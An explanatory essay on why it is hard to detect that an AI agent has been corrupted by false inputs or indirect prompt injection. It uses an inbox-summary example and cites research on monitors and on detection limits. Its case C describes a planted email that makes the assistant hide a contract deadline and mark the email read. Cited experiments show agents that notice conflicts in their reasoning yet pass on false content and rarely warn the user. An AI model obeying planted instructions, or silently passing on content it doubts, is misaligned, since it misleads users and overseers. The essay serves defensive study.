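# Why it is hard to detect that an AI agent has been corrupted by false or malicious inputs

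## What is a corrupted AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. It reads text, produces either an answer or a request to an outside program, reads what the program sends back, and repeats. People use agents to sort mail, search the web, write software and deal with customers. Much of what an agent reads comes from someone other than its user, and some of it is false or malicious. An agent is corrupted in a given run when such material changes its answer or actions.

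A false input is untrue content that contains no instruction, such as an email with the wrong date. It may be an honest mistake. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in content the agent will read, hoping the agent will serve them instead of its user. An agent that follows a planted instruction is hijacked. In either case, the run usually ends with a fluent answer, and no program crashes.

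### The agent loop

Suppose an assistant summarises its user's inbox each morning and lists the deadlines it finds. Before the model does anything, ordinary software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a list of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment, and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have. The inbox assistant's list would contain only the developer's instructions, descriptions of two tools (one that fetches mail and one that marks it as read), and a request for today's summary.

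The software then turns the list into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model uses the whole sequence so far to calculate how likely each token is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end, and the calculation runs again. Every sentence of the morning summary is written this way. The model calculates how likely text is, so high model confidence is not the same as accuracy, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, points out.

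A tool call is also generated text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other code carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model receives a description of the tool and its results, but never the tool's code. If a result is false, the model can call a second tool to check it, but that tool's answer also comes back as text from other code.

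The software adds what each tool returns to the end of the context and queries the model again. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so earlier material stays in place until the context gets too long and the software replaces it with a condensed version. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. The inbox assistant might need two passes. In the first, the model produces a call to the mail tool. In the second, the forty emails are in the context and the model generates the summary from them, including any false sentence in the twelfth email.

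### Instructions and data arrive together

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the text format for its open gpt-oss models, shows what a finished context looks like. In its example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The context is one continuous string containing the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the definitions of the weather tools, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned data (sunny, 20 degrees). Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. The guide ranks the roles in case messages conflict, from system messages at the top to tool output at the bottom.

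These marks are just more tokens in the same string, and no mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence in a tool return. How far it respects the marks depends on its training. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can pass user-supplied text to a database as a parameter, and the database engine will never execute that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this vulnerability.

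*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and was still useful. *ASIDE* (2025), a later attempt to build the separation into the model's architecture, explains how the scoring works. Using a set of 9,160 instruction-and-input pairs, the tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

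Those nine models are old now, but newer ones have the same difficulty. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes wrapping identical passages in different role marks and training classifiers to recover the role from a model's internal activations. Because the words never varied, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the marks. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the marks were correct, 83% when there were no marks, and 85% when the marks attributed everything to the user. The model's internal record of who is speaking apparently depends more on the style of the text than on its label. This example is one conversation in one model, though the paper reports similar results for others.

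Models also resolve conflicting instructions rather arbitrarily. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no single reply could satisfy. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved memory note. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model in every setting followed an operator's policy less often when it was at the start of the system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message.

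The official ranking did have some effect on the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect it. More important for detection, at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict flagged the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues counted these replies by keyword, so they may have missed some, and the conflicts were over harmless things like file locations. Still, the models usually followed one instruction without mentioning the other.

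Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave much of the problem unsolved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt a run, for instance through the arguments of a tool call, even when the agent has followed no outside instruction. An assistant can't avoid this risk by ignoring data, because its job includes using data such as the deadline in an email.

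### Three versions of one inbox

Suppose the user has an expense report due on Thursday and a supply contract to sign by Friday. The assistant might see any of three versions of this inbox.

| Case | What is in the inbox | What the assistant does | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All mail is clean. The contract email gives the deadline as Friday. | Fetches the mail and writes the summary. | "Two deadlines: expense report on Thursday, supply contract on Friday." |
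| B | The contract email gives the deadline as next Wednesday, which is false. | Fetches the mail and writes the summary. | "Two deadlines: expense report on Thursday, supply contract next Wednesday." |
| C | The contract email correctly says Friday. A planted email tells the assistant to leave that deadline out and mark the contract email as read. | Fetches the mail, marks the contract email as read and writes the summary. | "One deadline: expense report on Thursday." |

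All three summaries read equally well. The assistant in case B even did its job faithfully, since it reported what the email said. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe this situation in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They argue that stopping models from hallucinating would not be enough, because an AI can interpret its inputs accurately, produce the corresponding output, and still be fully corrupt. In case C, the compromise is also hidden. The answer the user sees contains no sign of it, and the contract email has lost the unread marker that might have led the user to open it.

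### Kinds of corruption, and two things that resemble them

Case B is the simplest kind of corruption: the agent gives the user a false belief by passing on something untrue. Case C is a hijacked action, which can be more serious than marking an email. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email search that returns a message containing an instruction to delete a project folder. The user in case C also ends up with a false belief, but only case C involves an attacker's instruction, which the agent carried out.

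A planted memory or file does its damage in later runs. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's agent software loads a project's instruction file at the start of a session and sends the full content with every request. A bad line in that file would therefore reach the model every time. If the inbox assistant had saved a note that the supplier's emails are unimportant, it might keep omitting the supplier's deadlines for weeks, and anyone who checked the mail from one of those days would find nothing wrong with it. The essay on Schneier on Security notes that an injection can also survive when a long conversation is condensed into a summary.

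An agent is corrupted, in the sense used here, only if false or planted input caused its behaviour. This excludes ordinary model errors, such as when the inbox is clean but the model writes Thursday where the email says Friday, or omits the contract altogether. It also excludes cases where an agent exceeds its task without any bad input, for example if the assistant is asked only for a summary but writes to the supplier and accepts the terms.

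A model that overlooks the contract in a clean inbox may produce the same summary, word for word, as in case C. To test whether the planted email caused the omission, a researcher can remove it and run the assistant again several times. If the email was the cause, the deadline should reappear. This comparison is easy for a researcher who planted the email, but a user reading the summary has no clean copy of the inbox and no reason to want one.

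It also follows that an agent can read a planted instruction without being corrupted, as long as it ignores it, and this happens often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attempts OpenAI knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail, although one planted email from 2025 worked half the time in testing. Detecting malicious text is therefore different from detecting a corrupted agent, and a test of one kind of detector can't simply replace a test of the other.

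### What it means to detect corruption

Someone could catch the problem before the agent acts, during the run, or afterwards. The software that Anthropic describes lets developers attach their own code, called hooks, to run before a tool executes, after it returns and when the agent finishes. This code runs outside the model's context. In case C, a check on the returned mail might find the planted email. A check before the next tool call might flag an attempt to mark messages as read when the request was only for a summary. A check at the end could look for missing deadlines if it had a list of deadlines to compare against.

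The agent itself might detect the corruption, if it remarks on something odd in its context. A separate filter might also detect it, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that assesses another model's input, output or trace (the ordered record of a run). The user or someone on the operator's staff might notice it too. Zhang and colleagues note that conventional software has endpoint detection and response teams, who watch running systems and step in when something fails. They argue that applications built on language models need an equivalent, and that it will be harder to provide because ordinary defects tend to have explicit symptoms, while failures in these applications are implicit and depend on context.

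People also mean different things by successful detection. A user who learns on Monday that the contract has lapsed has detected that something went wrong, but doesn't yet know whether the cause was a planted email, a false date or a mistake by the model.

For an automatic detector there are standard measures. Suppose the assistant runs 1,020 times, and 20 of those runs are corrupted. The detector raises an alert on 18 of the 20, so its true-positive rate, the share of corrupted cases it flags, is 90%. It also raises an alert on 50 of the 1,000 clean runs, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean cases it flags, is 5%. That makes 68 alerts, of which 18 are real. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 18 out of 68, or about 26%. (Plain accuracy is a poor guide: a detector that never raised an alert would be right in 98% of these runs.)

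Precision depends on how common corruption is. If p is the share of runs that are corrupted, then

precision = (true-positive rate × p) / (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

In a laboratory test with 500 corrupted and 500 clean runs, this detector would raise 450 real alerts and 25 false ones, for a precision of about 95%. In an office where 20 runs are corrupted and 10,000 are clean, it would raise 18 real alerts and 500 false ones. Someone would have to read about 29 alerts to find each real one, and 2 of the 20 corrupted runs would still go undetected.

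## Why does a corrupted output look normal?

The assistant in case C wrote its summary the way it writes every summary, by generating likely text from its context. The planted email was part of that context and made a summary without the contract likely. This process doesn't produce garbled sentences or error messages. To spot the corruption from the summary alone, a person or program would have to know what the assistant would have written without the planted email. That is hard to know because runs without the email also differ from one another, and usually nobody has a correct answer to compare the summary with.

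### Sampling and temperature

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / (sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. Suppose the summary could begin with "Two" or "You", and "Two" scores 3 points higher. "Two" is then about 20 times as likely as "You" at temperature 1, about 4.5 times as likely at temperature 2, and about 400 times as likely at temperature 0.5. The software draws a token at random using these probabilities. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

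The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, which should make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The token scores for one user's request therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the server. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the model picks.

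Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate speed test, a server took 42 seconds to do what had previously taken 26.

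People who use a hosted model may not be able to set the temperature to 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. The guide adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models that allowed it.

### How far apart two clean runs can get

Queens is in New York City, so this variation is harmless. But in an agent, a different word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different text, which goes into the context for every later step.

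Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this process in 60,000 runs of coding agents. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on the same 500 software problems. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first agent searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes through the 500 problems, depending on the combination.

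The final text varies even more than the actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 office-type tasks to six models, ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Those models are old and ran at a temperature of 1.0, but current agents are still inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were repeated under identical conditions, the score changed on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of a task left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

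*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the strongest models of October 2026. The benchmark, from the talent network Toptal, has 100 programming tasks chosen for difficulty, and each model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with full marks at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15. The gap would probably be smaller on easier tasks.

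An operator who sees the inbox assistant do something slightly different from yesterday therefore has little reason for alarm.

### "A language model can say anything"

People often put the problem more strongly, saying that a language model can say anything. This is nearly true, in a specific sense. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of a number is always positive. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So at any temperature above zero, every finite text has some probability of appearing. (The exceptions come from the surrounding software, which may discard the least likely tokens or force the output into a fixed format.)

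The probabilities are very unequal, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens. If each token of a natural ten-token summary has a probability of 90%, that summary will appear in about 35% of runs. A text whose ten tokens each have a probability of one in a million will appear once in 10^60 runs, so in practice never. Nearly all of the probability is on a tiny fraction of the possible texts, although for a page-long answer that fraction can still include an enormous number of wordings.

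This matters for detection because a clean assistant could in principle produce any summary. Even the summary in case C could come from a clean inbox, either because the model missed something or because the inbox really has only one deadline. Since an uncorrupted agent could almost always have written the text, a detector has to estimate how much more likely the text is after corruption than before, which requires some information about both situations.

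### No correct answer to compare with

There is usually a way to tell when ordinary software gives a wrong result. For example, a tester can compare the tax a payroll program calculates for a given salary with a figure an accountant worked out by hand. Some language model tasks are also easy to check. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so it was trivial to check whether an answer was correct or the same as last time.

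An assistant asked to "summarise my inbox and list the deadlines" can list them in any order and in any words. If a colleague wrote "it would be great to have your comments by Monday", a good assistant might or might not count that as a deadline. Tool arguments scored only 0.52 for consistency on Yagubyan's deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on the clearly specified tasks. Many of the runs that differed may have been reasonable readings of the request.

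The user also has no reliable list of this week's deadlines to check the summary against. If they had one, they wouldn't need the summary. They could read all forty emails and make the list themselves, but then the assistant would have saved them no work, and in case B they would still find the same false date.

Defining a correct result for an open-ended task is possible but takes a lot of effort, even when the request is short. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for their benchmark, where the median request is 148 words long. Every task has a reference solution by an experienced engineer and a grading program with a median of ten weighted criteria. The program must give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 35 of the tasks, they also wrote alternative correct solutions to make sure the program would accept them.

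Even so, specifications of this kind are often wrong. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with tests. The auditors found material faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of them. Some tests of this type reject valid solutions or accept incomplete ones. Programming is also unusually easy to check because a computer can run the code, whereas nobody writes a grader for a daily summary of somebody's inbox.

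### A limit on every detector

How well a detector can possibly do depends on how much the clean and corrupted cases differ in what it sees. Let x be whatever the detector observes in one run, for example the text of the summary. Let P(x) be the probability of observing x in a clean run, and Q(x) the probability of observing it in a corrupted run. The total variation distance between them is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between Q(x) and P(x). It is 0 if clean and corrupted runs produce exactly the same mix of observations, and 1 if no observation can occur in both. For any detector,

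true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

To prove this, suppose a detector raises an alert for some set of observations. Its true-positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over that set, and its false-positive rate is the sum of P(x), so the difference between the rates is the sum of Q(x) − P(x). This sum is largest when the set contains every observation for which Q(x) is greater than P(x) and none for which it is smaller. Because P and Q each add up to 1, the total amount by which Q exceeds P on some observations equals the total amount by which P exceeds Q on others. The largest possible sum is therefore half the total absolute difference between P and Q. A detector that makes some decisions by coin flip can't do better, because its result is an average of the results of several such rules.

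The limit applies equally to a keyword filter, an LLM judge and a human expert, provided they see nothing but x.

Suppose the inbox in case C is busier. It contains the contract deadline, which the attacker wants to hide, and a number of other deadlines that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 each morning. (This standard model for counts of independent events gives a probability of e^−4 × 4^k / k! for exactly k other deadlines.) Suppose also that the assistant makes no mistakes of its own, and that the monitor sees only the number of deadlines in the summary. With k other deadlines, that number is k + 1 in a clean run and k in a corrupted run.

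A sensible monitor would flag short lists. Suppose it raises an alert whenever the summary has three deadlines or fewer. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 other deadlines are 1.8%, 7.3%, 14.7% and 19.5%, so the monitor catches about 43% of attacks. It also flags 24% of clean runs, because a clean summary has three or fewer deadlines only if there are at most two others. The difference between these two rates is the probability of exactly three other deadlines, about 0.195. This is also the total variation distance, so no other rule based on the count can achieve a larger difference. Raising an alert for lists of four or fewer catches 63% of attacks but also flags 43% of clean runs, and the difference is still 0.195.

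In the office from the previous section, with 20 corrupted runs and 10,000 clean ones, the first rule would produce about 9 real alerts and 2,400 false ones.

More information would help this monitor, though a cleverer algorithm would not. Suppose it can also see the mail and accurately list the deadlines in it. Suppose also, more realistically, that the assistant mistakenly omits a deadline in 4% of clean runs. If the monitor raises an alert whenever the summary lacks one of these deadlines, it catches every attack of this kind, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is now 0.96. It could be even closer to 1 if the monitor also recognised the planted email, which a clean inbox wouldn't contain.

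In case B, the supplier's email itself gives the wrong date, so reading the email doesn't help the monitor. The summary agrees with the email as often as it would in a clean run. The monitor would need an outside record that the email could not have altered, such as the signed contract.

| What the monitor can check | Largest possible difference, case C | Largest possible difference, case B |
|---|---|---|
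| The number of deadlines in the summary | at most 0.195 | 0 |
| Whether the summary agrees with the mail | 0.96 | 0 |
| Whether the summary agrees with the signed contract | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These are the best possible results, and a real monitor may do much worse. The second row assumes a monitor that reads forty emails without error. If the monitor is a language model, it also has to read the planted email without obeying it. An operator would also have to know P and Q to find the best rule. The operator can estimate P from past runs, if those were clean, but the attacker chooses what the corrupted runs look like.

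### How many runs it takes

Some attacks work only some of the time. Suppose someone plants a note in the assistant's memory that makes it drop a deadline on some mornings, raising the share of summaries with a missing deadline from the usual 4% to 10%. The monitor that can see the mail will catch each missing deadline, and the operator can restore it. But the operator will also want to know whether the cause is an attack or ordinary error, and a single omission is weak evidence either way. The total variation distance between a normal run and one with the planted note is only 0.06.

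The evidence does build up over many runs. Suppose the operator is willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is still 4%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has gone up to 10%. The usual formula for the number of runs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.04)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This comes to about 92 runs. In 92 runs, the operator would expect about 4 omissions without the attack and 9 with it. At one summary a day, that means three months of waiting.

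This calculation is also optimistic, because it uses an approximation that slightly understates the runs needed for such small numbers and assumes the operator already knows the normal rate is 4%. An operator who has to measure that rate too needs roughly 220 clean runs and 220 suspect ones. Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for coding agents, using the run-to-run variation they had measured. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, a tester typically needs nine full passes through the 500 problems for each agent to detect a 2-point change in the success rate, and 36 passes to detect a 1-point change.

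A consistent attack is easier to find. If the planted note removed one deadline every morning, the average count would fall from 5 to 4, and even the monitor that only counts deadlines could detect the drop after about 25 mornings.

But many attacks happen only once. Someone who wants a particular contract to lapse needs just one summary to omit its deadline. A single omission wouldn't show up as a change in rate across runs, so the monthly figures would look normal.

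### Is randomness to blame?

The randomness of language models does not fully explain why a corrupted output looks normal. Zhang and colleagues do point to it, writing that formal methods can provide strong guarantees for ordinary software components, but that the non-determinism of language models makes comparable guarantees unattainable.

One way to test this idea is to remove the randomness by running the inbox assistant at temperature 0 on a server with Thinking Machines' modified arithmetic. In case B, the assistant reads that the contract is due next Wednesday and gives the user this false date on every run. In case C, if the planted email works once, it works every time on that inbox. Both summaries still look as normal as they did before.

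The Poisson example doesn't depend on randomness in the model either. The assistant in that example made no mistakes, and the number of deadlines varied only because the mail differs from day to day. The monitor would have the same limit of 0.195 even if the assistant were deterministic.

Randomness alone does not make errors hard to detect. Some sorting programs choose at random which items to compare first, so they take different steps each time, but anyone can check that the finished list is in order. The coding agents that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested were very inconsistent, yet the graders gave every run a definite score. A random system can still be checked if somebody has supplied a specification. Errors seem to be hard to detect mainly because the specification is missing and the monitor's view is limited.

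Still, randomness makes corruption harder to detect because it gives every odd result an innocent explanation. An operator who sees a strange summary, runs the assistant again and gets a normal one may reasonably conclude that the first was a glitch. Yagubyan points out that finding a failure's cause requires reproducing it, and that variation makes failures intermittent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that auditing compliance is more complicated when an agent takes a different sequence of actions each time. In terms of the limit above, random errors that occur in both clean and corrupted runs can only bring P and Q closer together.

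Consistent answers could also give users false confidence. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs with four models, reports that agents were more often correct on questions where they took the same actions every time. On the hardest questions, however, the reverse was true for three of the four models under one scoring method, and some agents confidently gave the same wrong answer again and again. Those were ordinary errors, not attacks, but a false email should have a similar effect, because if the user in case B has doubts and asks five times, all five runs read the same email.

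Determinism makes it easier for a researcher to test whether the planted email caused the omission in case C. If the assistant's output varies randomly, the test takes many runs with the email and many without, because the assistant might drop the deadline by chance in either case. If the assistant is deterministic, one run of each shows whether removing the email changes the summary, which also makes replaying a run after an incident more useful. The researcher still has to suspect that email and know that the contract belongs on the list.

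## Can the agent itself tell that it has been given false information?

The agent reads any false input first and is in some ways the best placed to notice it. It can compare the suspect text with the user's request, earlier tool returns, and facts the model learned in training. In case B, the assistant might have noticed a second email that gave Friday as the deadline. In 2026, several research groups secretly changed what tools returned to test how often agents would notice. Agents usually react to an error message, but they are much less reliable when the false return looks plausible. Even when an agent notices a problem, it often passes on the false content anyway.

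### Secretly changing what a tool returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using 14 models and three tools. Their software let each tool run normally, then changed only the part of its output that mattered for the answer.

The first tool was web search. The agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results so that a chosen wrong answer fitted the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Other versions of the test used an unrelated answer ("11") or an invented one ("Teslan Fengrave").

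In the second task, the agent had to summarise three documents and could hand each one to a sub-agent, a separate language model that reads a document and reports back. The researchers replaced one main claim in each report with a false one. For example, one document was the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers changed the sub-agent's report to describe the transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

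The third tool ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems it also reversed the sign.

Yang and colleagues report two main measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer contains the false content, out of the runs in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate for only those items that the model gets right without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages for plausible false returns:

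| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models differed a lot. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. But Muse adopted 67.7% of the false search answers, so its resistance with one tool didn't carry over to the other.

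Less plausible content fooled the agents less often. They adopted unrelated search answers, such as "11", in 12.6% of runs and invented ones in 36.9%. They also adopted 24.5% of arithmetic results that were off by a factor of 2 to 101. A reversed sign deterred them more than a large error did. Among the smaller arithmetic errors, agents adopted 56.3% of the results that kept their sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

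Stronger models have the same problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49 to 59% and override rates of 33 to 40%. The test was small, with one run per question, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Is it wrong to trust a tool?

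Some of this deference is reasonable. Developers give agents tools because models make mistakes, and an agent that rejected its calculator's output whenever it expected a different answer would usually be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the model alone is right with probability q and the tool with probability r. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that we only look at disagreements where one of them is right. The probability that the tool is the one that is right is

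r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)].

The 14 models averaged 54.7% on the search questions without the search tool. If search results are right 95% of the time, then when a model and the tool disagree and one of them is right, it is the tool in about 94% of cases. For arithmetic, where the models averaged 85.3%, the figure is 99.4% for a code executor that is right 99.9% of the time. An agent with no other information should therefore trust the tool in both cases.

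Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection and addressed it with the override rate, which excludes items for which the model needed the tool. On the remaining items, the tool's false output replaced an answer that the model could usually have given by itself.

However, researchers calculate the override rate using items they know the model gets right, and the model itself doesn't know which items those are. In the search example, an agent that always followed the tool would have an override rate of 100%, yet over many ordinary searches it would be right far more often than an agent that never used the tool. A high override rate therefore shows that false returns do damage, but not that trusting tools is a bad policy. The rate is also slightly imprecise, because an item counts even if the model got it wrong in one of its three attempts, and because the model might sometimes give the plausible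 wrong answer anyway.

The agent's deference is harder to defend when it has good reason to doubt the tool's result. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. If a model is right 99% of the time on questions this easy and search is right 95% of the time, the formula gives search only a 16% chance of being right when they disagree. Several models still switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false search results. More generally, the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for facts that change quickly. I would expect a larger gap if the agents properly considered how likely their own answers were to be out of date.

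An agent that defers to a tool's output, such as search results, can still tell the user that it expected a different answer.

In case B the assistant is worse off than any of these agents. The model has no prior information about when a supplier's contract is due, so the false email has nothing to override. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues asked seven models 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents. The models saw only a sub-agent's report on each document, with one decisive sentence changed, and they chose the false option 94.7% of the time. Without the report, they had scored 40.3%, and much of that score was probably guesswork, since the questions had four options.

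### Errors that announce themselves

An error message makes a big difference. Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel booking system and a file system, for a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, the software introduced one of four kinds of fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an explicit error. The fourth kind was silent. The call succeeded but returned wrong data, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list that lacked one item.

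Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a silent error, and 26.8% of runs with no error. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within a percentage point of each other, even though these errors call for different responses, which suggests that agents react mainly to the error message. To catch a silent error, an agent has to check the content against other information. For example, if a tool returns an impossibly high fuel level, the agent can compare it with the size of the tank.

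If we treat the agent's remarks as a detector, they catch 58.8% of false tool returns and wrongly flag 26.8% of sound ones. Given 20 false returns and 10,000 sound ones, they would flag about 12 of the false returns and 2,680 of the sound ones.

These figures depend on how Kraishan decided what counts as treating a result as a problem. A language model read each tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there was a fault. One author also coded 100 runs by hand. On the 92 that both had coded, they agreed 85.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

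kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two coders would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance, and they achieved 69% of the possible improvement over that. This is decent, but only one coder was human, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. An agent that noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it also counts as having missed it. Random coding errors would tend to shrink the gap between explicit and silent faults, so they are unlikely to have created it.

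Kraishan also checked whether each run recovered, meaning that it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. After a silent fault, 60.4% of runs did, close to the 63.3% rate at which fault-free runs match each other. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. But this measure doesn't capture the kind of harm in case B. If an agent reads a false value and repeats it to the user, the environment can end up in the correct state while the user believes something untrue.

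Reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they answer, may not be more alert to false information. Kraishan compared three of them with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, although they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The comparison can't settle the question, because it covered only three pairs of older models and the difference in noticing was clearest in only one family.

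Silent failures also occur without any attacker or experimenter. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents can use through a platform called ToolUniverse. Manual checks confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the databases' interfaces for other programs, and 25 in the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. For instance, one database's website lists the predicted antimicrobial activity of each peptide, but its interface omits the field. An agent that doesn't know the field exists is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

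Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally told the user about explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as a list that had been cut short. They give no count for this. They built the test cases around suspected failures, so 91 out of 198 is weak evidence of how common such failures are in normal use.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

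Kraishan's coding could only pick up what an agent wrote after the tool return. Yang and colleagues looked at the reasoning that models write before their final answer, since users often don't see that reasoning. They chose runs in which the agent had adopted plausible false content, and used a language model to search the reasoning for any mention of a conflict or of the correct answer.

The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen3 reasoning models, whose full reasoning was available. With the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. All of these runs still ended with the false number, and only 12 of the 528 warned the user. With web search, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in about half of the runs and the correct answer in about a fifth. Only one of the 1,401 answers warned the user.

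The "conflict" label is broad, since it includes complaints about rounding and formatting. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence that a model detected the false information. Conflicts appeared in the GPT models' reasoning in only 4 to 15% of runs, but OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and many runs had no summary. The full reasoning may have contained fewer doubts, or the summaries may have left them out.

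Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content from search or code included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it passed on false content. Without Muse Glimmer-30B, the overall rate was 1.5%.

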